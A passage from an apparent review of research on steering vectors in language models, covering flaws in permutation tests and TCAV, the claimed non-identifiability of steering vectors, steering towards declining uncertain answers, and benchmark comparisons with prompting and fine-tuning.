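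The third test is flawed because it can miss even a perfectly consistent concept. If every pair has exactly the same difference d, flipping signs at random and averaging gives a positive or negative multiple of d. Once the researchers rescale it to the same side effect, it is identical to the real vector or its reverse. About half of the "random" directions then tie with the real one, so the p-value is around 0.5.

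In practice, a quarter of the sign-flipped directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing these similarities with the p-value. The same problem can affect TCAV, since its score also doesn't depend on a vector's length. If a concept accounts for much of the variation in the activations, CAVs trained on shuffled labels will often point in nearly the same direction as the concept or nearly the opposite one, and the permutation test will have little power.

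The researchers ran a positive control, because a failed test means little unless the test can be passed. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite towards continuing English text in French, and both passed a similar set of tests. But neither still passed when the researchers slightly relaxed the assumption that the signs are random.

### Many vectors with one effect

The random directions also show that when one vector steers a model successfully, others may too. In the sycophancy experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect.

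Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For a small step, the change in the logits is approximately Jv, where J is a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation. If there is a vector n with Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv

and v + n steers exactly as v does. The algebra is correct, but it needs an n that the later layers ignore for every prompt, and J changes with the prompt. J also has far more rows than columns, because a model chooses between tens of thousands of word pieces while an activation has a few thousand numbers. Nothing in its shape guarantees that such an n exists.

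As evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations vary almost entirely within about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and about 130 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. This does not show that later layers ignore the remaining dimensions. In the invented example, the number a₂ never varies on ordinary text, yet adding to it changes the output. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the connection.

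They also tested the claim by adding random vectors at right angles to v and scoring the resulting text for five traits, such as formality. The scores differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is negligible by convention. But adding a random vector as long as v shifted the logits 54–105% as much as v itself had. The two vectors are therefore equivalent for the trait scores but not for the model's output as a whole.

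In one comparison, two sentiment vectors for Llama gave similar scores even though they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). This would be surprising if steering had changed the sentiment much. Similar results from two vectors are informative only when each vector clearly changes the text compared with unsteered output.

The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that a trait score can't identify a unique vector, which is narrower than the paper's title. Braun and colleagues' results with seven prompt formats also suggest this. It is still unknown whether many vectors have the same effect on everything a model writes.

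### Steering as a practical tool

Much of this matters little to someone who only wants to change what a model writes. TCAV depends on the assumption that a tiny step along a vector represents more of a concept. Steering actually moves the model's activations along the vector, so anyone can compare the text before and after. This is an advantage because the claim "adding this vector makes the model decline more questions" can be true even if the vector isn't the model's own representation of anything.

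Sadeghi and Becker tested such a claim with 4,000 factual questions. They separated wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again from those it repeated nearly every time. Steering towards "unknown" made the model decline to answer more often, mainly on questions where it rarely repeated its wrong answer.

| Increase in declined questions, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
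|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wrong answers | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident wrong answers | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain wrong answers, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The vector has a large benefit on uncertain errors and causes only a small loss of correct answers, while a random direction with the same side effect helps much less. The vector may still not represent "unknown", because many of its examples were declined questions.

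A measured effect applies only to the prompts and outputs tested. When Luo and colleagues built anti-sycophancy vectors from a new set of factual claims, the correct answer's lead rose in Qwen3-14B but fell in Gemma-3-27B. The share of correct choices did not reliably improve in any of the three models tested.

Steering also performed worse than prompting in AxBench. Prompting scored 0.894, while steering with the difference of means scored 0.239 and steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored lower still. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the result for autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. The autoencoders' low scores were therefore partly due to how researchers had chosen the features, not only to what the autoencoders had learned.
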